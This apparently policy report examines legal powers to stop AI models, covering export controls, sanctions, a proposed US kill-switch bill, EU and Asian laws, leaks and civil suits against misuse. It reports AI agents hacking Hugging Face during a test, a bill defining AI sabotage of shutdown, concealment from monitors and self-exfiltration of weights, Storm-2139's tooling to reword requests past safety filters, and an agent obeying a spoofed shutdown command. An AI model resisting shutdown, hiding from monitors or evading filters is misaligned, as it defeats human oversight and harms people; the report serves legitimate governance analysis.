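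Within days, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams accounts and other Microsoft 365 services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had acted without notice. It argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension and that Microsoft was applying European law in India, where that law had no force. India's government said that it did not recognise unilateral sanctions.

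Microsoft restored all the services later that month, shortly before a scheduled hearing. Christakis reports no ruling, so the case seems to have ended without a decision on whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend a customer in India because of EU law. Microsoft said it was in discussions with the EU about continuing the service. As of September 2025, nobody had published a licence or any other assurance that Microsoft could lawfully resume. Microsoft may have restored the services because of the lawsuit, or because the EU had reassured it.

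There is also no public evidence that the EU told Microsoft to cut Nayara off. EU sanctions bind people and companies in the EU, including the European subsidiaries of foreign groups. Christakis thinks that a company whose code, support and staff cross borders may find it safest to suspend a sanctioned customer everywhere, then work out what it can legally supply. Adobe did much the same in October 2019, when it announced that it would end its services throughout Venezuela because of a US executive order. Within weeks it obtained a licence and restored them.

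Anthropic couldn't separate its American users from its foreign ones, and Microsoft may have been unable to separate its European operations from the rest quickly enough. Each company risked a penalty if it cut off too little, while its customers would bear most of the harm if it cut off too much. Governments can therefore expect a large provider to comply quickly, but also to go further than the law requires. Lawsuits such as Nayara's discourage providers from cutting off too much, though a company that loses its email or main software may be seriously damaged before a judge hears the case.

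### Foreign users and their governments

Many of the people who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lived in countries allied with the United States. The withdrawal weakened some allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) recounts that Group of Seven leaders reportedly discussed a way for vetted allies and companies to regain access. Allied governments could ask Washington for access, but they had no formal part in the decision to end it.

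Even an order aimed at one person can endanger a whole institution. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, he reportedly lost his email account, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had disconnected him. Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after news reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

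European governments want to depend less on American providers. In June 2026 the European Commission presented a package that its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said was meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The package would require government agencies to put sensitive work on services with more European control. Chavez doubts that changing who owns the providers would achieve the package's goal, since a European company may still rely on American chips, software or models.

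The American companies have responded with "sovereign" services that European staff operate separately. Microsoft also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if Microsoft had to stop serving them. Chavez thinks such measures can slow a cut-off or give a customer grounds to challenge it, but cannot prevent one, because a sanctions order overrides the provider's contracts.

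Keeping copies abroad as insurance would make it harder to shut down a dangerous model. A European partner that held a model's weights and could run them without the developer would be safe from an order like the one of 12 June. But if the model turned out to be dangerous, the US government would have to persuade the partner's government to act. The partner's copy would also increase the risk of theft.

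Chavez would restrict the power to cut off allies rather than abolish it. He proposes a short list of permitted reasons, including the theft of model weights. He would require notice in ordinary cases and allow a faster procedure in emergencies. An order against a whole model would have to be the narrowest one that addressed the concern, and AI systems that run essential public services would stay on. These limits seem workable for a service whose provider knows its customers.

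### A copy that someone else holds

The June directive worked fast because Anthropic controlled access to the two models, including through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It would not have stopped a stolen copy, which can run without an Anthropic account. If the China-linked group in Albergotti's report had copied the weights, it would have kept a working model while Anthropic's paying customers lost access. The directive would have cut the group off only if it had been using accounts.

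The letter would not have bound the holder either. BIS had informed only Anthropic that it needed a licence. BIS could also write to a thief it had identified, but a licence requirement covers exporting a model or transferring it to someone, and running a copy that is already abroad is arguably neither. A person with no property or business in the United States also has little reason to fear American penalties.

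Export controls might still help against a stolen copy on rented machines. BIS could send a similar letter to an American cloud provider whose foreign customer was running the stolen model, and the provider could switch off the customer's machines, as Anthropic switched off its service. Mayer Brown expects that BIS's reasoning could extend to any company offering AI through the cloud. But this would all depend on whether remote access counts as an export, which is the weakest part of the government's legal case.

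Sanctions like those on Nayara could reach more suppliers at once, because the EU named the customer and left each supplier to work out its own duties. A government that knew who held a stolen model could put that person or company on a sanctions list. Every cloud host, bank and software firm subject to its laws would then have reason to stop serving them.

Something similar happened to Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian parent. The EU had not sanctioned the bank, but the United States and Britain had sanctioned its parent. Other banks blocked its accounts, and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it. The bank was still solvent when it went bankrupt in April 2022.

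A listing would do little against someone who ran the model on their own hardware or rented servers from a bulletproof host such as Virtualine. It would also require a name, which Hugging Face did not have for the first week after its intrusion. Governments publish these lists, so the holder would learn of the listing as soon as the suppliers did and could move the file before the suppliers acted.

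## AI shutdown laws and whom they bind

When the US government wanted Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, it had no law made for stopping an AI model, so it used export control. A few laws and bills now directly address stopping AI. Most bind the company that develops a model or offers it to the public, and that company usually can't stop a copy that someone else holds.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

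On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the House of Representatives. Lieu's office wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, and presented the bill as a response to that episode and to the attack on Hugging Face. The bill was still a proposal in early October. According to Perez, the House had referred it to its Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection, and Moran was the only cosponsor.

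The bill would cover a company that operates a covered AI system, or a larger system that contains one, and offers that technology to third parties, for example as a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The secretary of homeland security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so the thresholds could change quickly.

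A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, end all user access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and "shut down" the technology. The bill doesn't define shutting down, though it lists it separately from stopping inference. The company would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of one. Four kinds of event count:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
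- Conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. One example in the bill is a system that gets access to its own weights without permission.

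None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail, in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. This exception could cover the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. The government could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the open internet, but OpenAI could reply that the whole run was a structured test. The jailbreak of Fable 5 also fits the list poorly, because nobody reported deaths, large losses or a model out of control. As drafted, the bill might not have authorised an order in either of the episodes its sponsors cite.

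### From the order to the appeal

The secretary could order the company to take action proportionate to a covered incident, but only after the incident had occurred. Evidence that one was about to happen would not be enough. The secretary would act through the director of CISA and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. This would give CISA, which mostly warns and advises, a part in issuing binding orders.

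The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system ran), notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would check this by audit, inspection or other forensic work. Among the American proposals that Perez compares, only this one requires companies to preserve the weights. The requirement makes sense because investigators may need the original weights to identify a copy, and because a mistaken order may have to be reversed.

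A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill gives these rights only to the company, not to customers such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable 5. It also doesn't limit how long an order lasts or set conditions for lifting it, so a company could end up negotiating to have the order lifted, as Anthropic did.

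Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the technology after 25 days, so a large American developer would almost certainly comply.

### A stolen model on rented servers

Suppose an American company earns several billion dollars a year from a model that cost more than $100 million to develop. A thief copies the weights, rents servers from a small hosting company abroad, and uses the copy privately to break into banks.

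The developer is a covered company, but it does not control the thief's servers. If the secretary ordered the developer to stop inference, its paying customers would lose the model while the thief still had it.

The theft itself would not be a covered incident, because the bill mentions a system that obtains its own weights but not a person who steals them. The bank raids might become a covered incident once they caused $100 million of damage. But the thief intended the raids, so the government would have to argue from the words "a developer or operator" that it is enough for the developer not to have intended them. If an AI agent had made the copy without permission, there would be a covered incident much sooner, but the order would still go to the developer.

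The thief runs the model but sells no access to it, and has earned far less than $500 million from it. The hosting company rents out machines, which probably doesn't count as operating the model or offering it to others, and the company is too small to be covered anyway. A large American cloud provider might be covered if it also sold the genuine model to customers. The government could then try to order the provider to suspend the thief's account, though the drafters do not seem to have intended this.

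The secretary could perhaps extend the bill to more hosts by changing its definitions. That would not help much in this case, because American officials would still need the other country's consent to enforce an order there. The bill lets them investigate abroad only "consistent with applicable law".

### What California tried earlier

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024 as part of S.B. 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill that September. According to Perez, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping a model's training, the model itself and all derivatives the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to set out in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

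A shutdown law that covers only models under the developer's control is fair to developers, who can't be expected to switch off a stranger's computer. But it doesn't cover a stolen copy or anything the thief makes from it.

Another clause of S.B. 1047 came closer to covering the invented case. In specified circumstances, it would have required the operator of a computing cluster (a large group of linked machines) to have a shutdown capability too. A host can switch off a machine without knowing anything about the model on it. The clause might not have applied to the rental of a few servers, since running a model takes much less hardware than training one, and California would have struggled to enforce it against a foreign host. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause.

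A narrower California law, the AI Transparency Act, took effect in August 2026 and does bind some people who hold copies. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed a system's ability to mark its output as made by AI, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee must then stop using the system, and the state's attorney general or certain local lawyers can ask a court to enforce this. A licensee that kept using the system would arguably hold an illegitimate copy, even though it had not stolen it. The law works because the developer knows who its licensees are.

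### Europe's power over general-purpose models

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model, one suited to many different tasks, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the request is effectively binding. Perez found no other binding provision for stopping a general-purpose model itself, rather than a system or service built on it.

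All three measures concern a model's presence on the market. A developer that keeps its weights private could comply by closing its service to Europeans. A developer that had published its weights could take down its own download page, but people who already had the files would keep them. If the weights were stolen, the developer never put the thief's copy on the market. The Commission might try to treat the thief as a provider if he sold access in Europe, but that argument would be unlikely to work if he only used the model privately.

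National authorities have separate powers to require the operator of an AI system that presents a risk to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. A thief could move a stolen file many times in that period. The Act also provides for a "stop" button or something similar in high-risk systems, which the people who supervise the system can use but public authorities cannot.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its systemic risks are not acceptable. The code lists self-replication as one way people might lose control of a model. Each company decides for itself whether its model's risks are acceptable.

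### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's law has the broadest wording. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to anyone who develops or uses the technology or provides services with it, regardless of revenue, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. The law seems to cover a thief running a stolen model in Korea, because the thief is using the technology.

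The power might be difficult to use in a real emergency because, as Perez points out, every central agency holds it and no dedicated institution supports it. The science minister can recommend that companies build in a shutdown function but can't require it under this law. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. It also funds research into how an emergency shutdown could work.

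Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect in March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities, who can also require a suspension or recall when necessary. The law gives officials a temporary power over systems that were already running when it took effect. They can have such a system suspended or terminated if they determine that it risks causing serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

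China's rules grew out of its controls on information. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop producing and transmitting it. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Newer rules on human-like chatbots require a provider to limit or stop its service if it discovers a major security threat, and to keep records. Fines under those rules run from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, which would be a small sum for a large company.

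The 2023 measures also cover services that reach mainland China from abroad. Under Article 20, the national internet regulator notifies the relevant bodies so that they can take "technical and other necessary measures", which in practice probably means blocking access. China can do that without a foreign government's help, but the model keeps running for users elsewhere, and blocking doesn't stop someone who holds a copy from using it privately.

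The table applies the main powers to the thief of the invented case, supposing that he runs the copy inside the country or bloc concerned:

| Law | Who can give the order | What must happen first | Would it reach the thief's private copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act (not enacted) | Secretary of homeland security | A covered incident | No, unless the secretary widens the definitions |
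| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Left to the Commission's discretion | Probably not, as the thief is not offering a model on the market |
| Korea, informatization act | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Probably, as the thief uses the technology |
| Vietnam, AI law | Competent state agencies | A serious incident | Possibly, as the power concerns the system |
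| China, 2023 measures | Regulators | A refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | Probably not, as the thief provides no service |

### How rare these powers are

Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. Only three of those, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, deal with stopping a system in operation, and under the EU instrument private parties do the stopping. None of the safety frameworks he read from three leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, provides for halting a model that is already running.

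"Seven out of forty" makes the powers look somewhat rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately. If he counted them as one entry, the result would be seven out of 28. He also leaves out laws for particular industries, such as vehicle codes, and general powers that officials can apply to AI, as the Commerce Department did in June. His main finding still holds, because few governments have given anyone clear authority to stop a running AI system, and where they have, the law gives little detail on how to do it.

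His study of AI incidents supports the same conclusion, with more uncertainty. In 340 of the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system, a stop was available. In the other 632, a stop would otherwise have been possible, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

The two language models that did the initial coding, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled their disagreements using his own review and rules fixed in advance. The result also depended heavily on a rule that classed harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases, and Perez accepts that another reader might call many of these technical. The 506 cases are therefore better evidence about deepfakes than about anything resembling a stolen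 model.

For agentic systems, which act over many steps with little supervision, the pattern was the opposite. Technology was missing in 30 cases and legal authority in five. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, too few to show what usually prevents someone from stopping a software agent.

Somebody stopped the AI system in 241 recorded incidents. Private decisions, such as a company withdrawing its product, account for 76 of these, agencies for 58, courts for 41, platforms and infrastructure companies for 34, and built-in technical mechanisms for 32. So companies that host or carry other people's AI do sometimes stop it, though AI laws rarely require them to. China's rules on human-like chatbots are an exception. They require app stores to refuse, suspend or remove an offending app, although this does not stop the model behind it.

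### Six places to stop a running system

An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that turns the model's output into actions. The two often run on different companies' servers, so stopping one can leave the other working. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene:

1. The model, by preventing further output. Instructions it has already issued may still take effect.
2. The agent's connections to tools and outside services. The program may find another tool.
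3. The server that runs the program. Someone can start the program again elsewhere.
4. The servers that run the model. The program may carry on with requests already under way.
5. The chips. Export controls limit who can buy them but not what the owner runs on them.
6. The power supply. Cutting it may destroy the logs that investigators need.

Stopping the agent at any of these places does not undo what it has already done, such as sending messages or completing payments. Those payments have to be recovered in some other way.

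In an ordinary deployment, the developer controls the model and the servers that run it, but it has no such control over a copy run from stolen weights. The parties who could still act against that copy are the outside services it uses, the hosting company, whoever controls the chips, and the electricity supplier. But Perez found no AI law in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, so existing laws are weakest where they matter most for a stolen copy.

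Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews a licence. A thief using such chips would need these renewals in any country. But the regulator would have no reason to refuse one until it learned that those chips were running a stolen model.

### An emergency power over hosts

Perez would give the agency that oversees an AI system emergency authority over infrastructure. The agency could order cloud providers, model-hosting services and operators of the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt specific activity when necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to identify the activity, give reasons, state the conditions for restarting and limit the disruption to other users. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed that it was still needed. The people affected could get a prompt review.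 Companies that share control of a system would also have to agree on a plan for interrupting it before deploying it.

This would fill the largest gap in the invented case if the host were in a country with such a law. The agency could send its order straight to the hosting company without showing that the thief met any revenue threshold. It also wouldn't have to wait for deaths or $100 million in losses.

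An obvious objection to a shutdown power is that someone will misuse it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department replaced it with another order that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An order to cut electricity to a whole data centre because of one stolen model would invite the same criticism. An order against a few named machines would be much easier to defend, since a mistake would harm fewer people.

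The order might also be fake. Perez describes how a stranger changed his display name to that of an AI agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. A customer's rival could similarly fool a hosting company by sending it an urgent demand that appears to come from an unfamiliar foreign agency. Perez would require someone to authenticate each command and verify the sender's authority by means that the agent can't influence.

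Giving one agency this power raises further problems. Perez is mainly concerned with coordination, since the agency would need contacts at every site, a workable order of steps and a way to confirm that each step had worked. Splitting the job between agencies would make this harder. But an agency that could order any host to stop any model could also abuse that power by threatening a company it disliked, and the company might give in without ever seeing a judge. Requiring reasons, an expiry date and quick review for each order would reduce that risk. These safeguards would work less well if the agency kept its evidence secret on national security grounds, which a government is quite likely to do when the case concerns a stolen model.

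Perez deliberately leaves aside how far such orders should reach across borders. If only some countries adopted his proposal, a thief could rent servers in one of the others. Even Korea's broad power would lose most of its practical force once the thief moved the model file out of Korea.

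## A company acting against misuse of its own model: LLaMA and Storm-2139

Even without a shutdown law, a developer can act against people who copy or abuse its model. It can send legal notices to websites or sue, relying on rights that owners of ordinary software also use. Meta sent notices in 2023, after strangers began sharing the weights of its language model LLaMA. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that was selling access to AI models on Microsoft's servers.

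### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to apply for access and accept a noncommercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The package held four versions of the model, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Vice reported in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that this was the first time a big technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

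The link was to a torrent. People who download a torrent fetch pieces of the file from one another's computers and can then supply those pieces to others. No single company stores the file, so there is no obvious party to ask to remove it.

Users also put LLaMA on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Meta could write to those companies. It was apparently filing takedown requests by the week after the leak. In a notice dated 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta (2023) complained about one GitHub repository (a project's collection of files). The contractor had looked at some of its forks, which are other users' copies of the repository, and believed that all or most of them infringed Meta's rights too. GitHub applied its rule for such claims about networks of more than 100 repositories and acted against all 403. The contractor accused the site of "hosting and/or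 facilitating the downloading" of LLaMA, so the notice doesn't show whether the repository held the weights or only a way to fetch them.

The model remained easy to get despite the notices. Soon after the leak, CyberScoop found it easily available through several torrents, and someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. People on 4chan claimed they were already running it at home. Meta did not deny the leak and said it would keep sharing models with researchers.

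### What a copyright notice can do

American copyright law shields a website from liability for what its users upload if, among other conditions, the site promptly removes material after receiving a proper notice. A site that refuses risks being sued itself. Notices are fast and cheap because no judge examines the claim first, and when a site like GitHub complies, the page usually disappears for visitors in every country.

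A notice has to specify what the host should remove and where it is. That works for a public download page, but copies that people have already downloaded keep running after the page is removed.

A developer could send the same sort of notice to a cloud provider, because the law also covers material that a provider stores for its customers. If a thief kept the weights on a rented American server, the provider would have a reason to delete them. But the developer would have to find them, and its copyright claim might be wrong.

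### Rights in a file of numbers

Meta's notice claimed copyright in LLaMA, which it identified only by name and by a link to a blog post. The law is unsettled on whether model weights can have copyright. American law requires a human author, but an automatic process sets the individual numbers in a weight file during training. A developer could argue that its engineers chose the training data, the structure of the model and the settings, but those choices look more like designing a method than writing something, and American copyright does not protect methods. The same file might still have copyright in Britain, where the 1988 copyright act protects some computer-generated works that have no human author and gives the right to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create them.

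GitHub's removal of 403 repositories is no evidence either way, because GitHub had little to lose by complying and might have lost a great deal in a dispute with Meta.

Trade secret law suits a private theft better. It protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, whether or not a human wrote it. A developer that guards its weights could sue the thief and anyone who took the file knowing it was stolen. In extraordinary circumstances, an American judge can send marshals to seize property without warning, to stop a secret from spreading.

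Publication usually ends that protection. The person who leaked the secret is still liable, but a stranger who downloads it from a public torrent is using something that is no longer secret. Meta's position would have been strongest in the first hours after the leak and would have weakened as more people obtained the file.

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Researchers who got LLaMA from Meta had accepted its licence, so if one of them passed the model on and Meta could identify that person, Meta could have sued them for breach of contract. The people who downloaded it from 4chan had made no agreement with Meta.

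Computer-misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punish people who access or use a computer without authority. They clearly apply to an intruder who steals weights from a developer's servers. They are much harder to apply to someone who later runs the weights on his own machine, since he has not accessed anyone else's. The LLaMA leak may not have involved an intrusion, if the person who leaked the model had Meta's permission to have it.

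A developer has good legal claims against someone who steals its model and against anyone who knowingly buys the stolen model from the thief. Its claims are much weaker against later holders, who run most of the copies after a public leak.

### Cracked software in Shenzhen

Cadence Design Systems, which sells software for designing chips and circuit boards, has tested how far American law reaches users abroad. It accused Yunjing, a Chinese maker of robot vacuum cleaners, and its subsidiaries of using cracked copies of its software, with the licence check disabled. The companies had downloaded the copies from a website outside the United States. The software reports to Cadence when someone runs it, and Cadence counted more than 200,000 unauthorised uses. It sued in California for breach of its licence agreement and under a law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

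Yunjing replied that it had done nothing in the United States. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín disagreed on 17 March 2026 because Cadence kept part of the lock, a licence file, in California, so getting round the lock counted as conduct there, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritorial Application of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* explains. She also held that her court had jurisdiction over the Chinese companies, because they allegedly knew the harm would fall on Cadence in California and because the licence agreement assigned disputes to Californian courts. The companies said they had never clicked "I agree", but the cracked installer had clicked it for them, and the judge treated that as consent.

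The blog calls the ruling right but sweeping. The ruling came early in the case, when Yunjing was asking the judge to dismiss it, so Cadence still has to prove what it alleges.

A developer might try the same argument against a foreign company running stolen weights, particularly if the developer had encrypted them and kept the keys on an American server. It would first have to show that the weights are a copyrighted work, which is unsettled. The thief might also have taken the weights in unencrypted form, for example from a machine that was running the model. An ordinary weight file has no installer that makes the user accept a licence, and it does not report back, so the developer would lack both a licence agreement and records like the 200,000 that helped Cadence. Even if the developer won, a Chinese court might not recognise the American judgment.

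### Songs and pictures inside the model

People other than the developer may also have rights over a model. If its weights contain copies of songs or pictures, the owners of those works could ask a court to act against any copy of the model, including a stolen one, even if the developer had no copyright of its own. Courts disagree about whether weights contain such copies. As described earlier, a Munich court found song lyrics in OpenAI's model, while the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's pictures.

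Getty's case shows how a claim against someone who merely holds a file would work in England. Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, said it had trained the model entirely abroad, and Getty dropped its claims about training and the model's outputs before the end of the trial. A&O Shearman's *Training and deploying AI models around the world*, written before the judgment, describes the remaining claim. Getty claimed that Stability had imported an infringing "article" into Britain, and had possessed or distributed it in the course of business, when it knew or had reason to believe that the article infringed. Getty therefore had to show that the weights were a copy of its pictures, and it lost on that point. If Getty had won, owners of pictures could have sued businesses that held the model in Britain, but probably not someone running it privately at home.

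A second Munich ruling, on 31 July 2026, concerned Suno, an American company with an AI music generator. GEMA, a German society that manages composers' rights, claimed that Suno had copied songs in the United States to train its model and that the model reproduced them in Germany. A foreign court would normally leave the American part to American judges, but a German statute lets a society like GEMA bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims*. The judges spent 31 of their 137 pages on American copyright law, found that Suno had broken it, and considered whether American law allowed an injunction. All three rulings came from courts of first instance, so higher courts could still change them.

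A developer would be unwise to encourage such a claim against a thief, because if the contents of the stolen copy's weights infringe the songwriters' rights, the original model infringes them too.

### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have obtained orders requiring companies to delete models, in cases about how the companies collected data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' pictures.

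In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled a case over its face-recognition system, which had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

These orders are meant to stop companies profiting from data they had no right to use. Deleting the data alone would not do that, because the model's weights would still contain what it learned from the data.

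The Rite Aid order comes closest to what a cross-border shutdown needs, since it extends to copies that other companies hold. But it bound only Rite Aid, so a supplier that ignored Rite Aid's instruction would not have disobeyed the FTC. The FTC also relies heavily on companies to report their own deletions. Both companies had agreed to their orders, and self-reporting may be enough for a pharmacy chain with shops and a reputation in the United States, but a thief abroad would have no such reason to cooperate.

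### How Storm-2139 used Microsoft's models

In July and August 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using stolen API keys to access its Azure OpenAI Service, which lets customers use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. API keys are codes that a customer's software uses to identify itself to the service. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*, some of the stolen keys belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The group's software identified which phrases the safety filters blocked, so users could reword their requests. It could also remove the hidden data that marks an image as made by AI. Users generated thousands of images that broke Microsoft's rules, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

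Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests the group ever held the models' weights. A user's request went through the group's relay server to Microsoft's computers, which ran the model and sent back the picture. Microsoft could therefore cut the group off on its own. Masada writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft revoked the group's access when it discovered the abuse. Microsoft needed a court only for the parts of the operation on other companies' systems.

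On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It filed the case under seal so the public and the group could not see it. The court let Microsoft take over a website the group relied on and redirect its traffic to Microsoft's investigators. It also let Microsoft demand information from other companies sooner than usual and have evidence preserved. The court unsealed the case in January 2025.

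By 27 February Microsoft had identified four people by name. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) places them in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and places other, unnamed defendants in Austria, Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid interfering with possible criminal proceedings.

Microsoft had to explain in its complaint why a Virginia court had jurisdiction over a group spread over so many countries. Two of the group's web addresses ended in .org and .net, and the companies that manage all such addresses are both in Reston, Virginia. The group had also sent images through a rented Amazon server in the state. As a fallback, Microsoft relied on a rule that lets a federal court count a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole country. A developer would have much weaker grounds for jurisdiction over someone running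 a stolen model on his own hardware in Iran, without an American web address or server.

Microsoft claims in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that the seizure effectively disrupted the group. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were and blamed one another. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others apparently sent the lawyers tips. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users. All this comes from Microsoft, which was advertising the benefits of its own lawsuit, and the company concedes that no disruption is complete in one day. The seizure clearly helped Microsoft identify people, and the company was preparing to refer suspects to police in the United States and abroad.

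### Suing people whose names nobody knows

An American judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if the applicant shows that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends, but the defendants must be notified before the judge issues it. In cybercrime cases, applicants usually want secrecy at the start because an operator who learned of the application could move to new servers.

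The applicant can also sue without knowing the defendants' names, by calling them "John Does" and identifying them by what they control, such as a web address. When Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a network of over ten million hijacked devices, the court called them Does 1–25 in its 2025 *Preliminary Injunction Order*. Such an order works because it also covers the companies that manage the domain names or servers, and these companies are easy to find and usually comply.

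After the first order, the plaintiff must try to reach the defendants. *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, 2023) describes how Microsoft does this. Hogan-Burney was a manager in the unit that brings the company's cases, and Ramsey was a technology litigator. Microsoft uses subpoenas to collect the defendants' email and messaging addresses, then writes to them at those addresses, in their own language if Microsoft knows what it is. It also publishes notices online. In a case over websites used for cybercrime, Microsoft warned five unnamed people that the court could enter judgment against them if they did not respond.

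Defendants sometimes appear in court. Two men whom Google accused of running a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, persuaded a judge to set aside a default that the court's clerk had entered against them. They argued that Google had not served them properly and that the court had no power over them. The judge later entered a default judgment against them anyway, according to SDNY Blog.

This procedure could be very useful against a stolen model. If investigators had traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to an American server, Hugging Face could have sued the server's unknown user and asked the court to order the host to disconnect the server. A developer that found its weights on a rented server could do the same. The order could also require the host to preserve the disk as evidence and say who had been paying for the machine. The developer would still need to prove that the file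 was its model, which is a separate technical problem.

### Mistakes by a court that hears one side

Hogan-Burney and Ramsey were answering two legal scholars, Asaf Lubin and João Marinotti, who had argued in 2021 that courts should stop granting Microsoft such orders. Lubin and Marinotti doubted that judges had the expertise to keep the orders narrow, particularly when no one was in court to oppose them. They also worried that the orders could harm third parties and foreign relations, and thought governments should build international institutions to do this work.

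Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that those institutions are years away and that people are being robbed now. They also point out that judges, who decide technical disputes every day, question Microsoft's witnesses at hearings. Both points are fair, but a judge who hears only Microsoft's witnesses will struggle to notice what they have left out or got wrong.

In 2014, a judge let Microsoft take over web addresses belonging to No-IP, a service that many ordinary people used to reach their home computers, because criminals were using it too. Nobody had told Vitalwerks, the company behind No-IP, which said that the seizure affected millions of innocent users (Techdirt, *Dangerous Ruling*, 2014). Hogan-Burney and Ramsey call it a brief outage caused by imperfect technical work, and say that Vitalwerks had seemed to be complicit with the criminals. But when Microsoft settled with Vitalwerks soon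 afterwards, it said it was confident that the company had not knowingly been involved, which it might have learned from a short phone call before the seizure.

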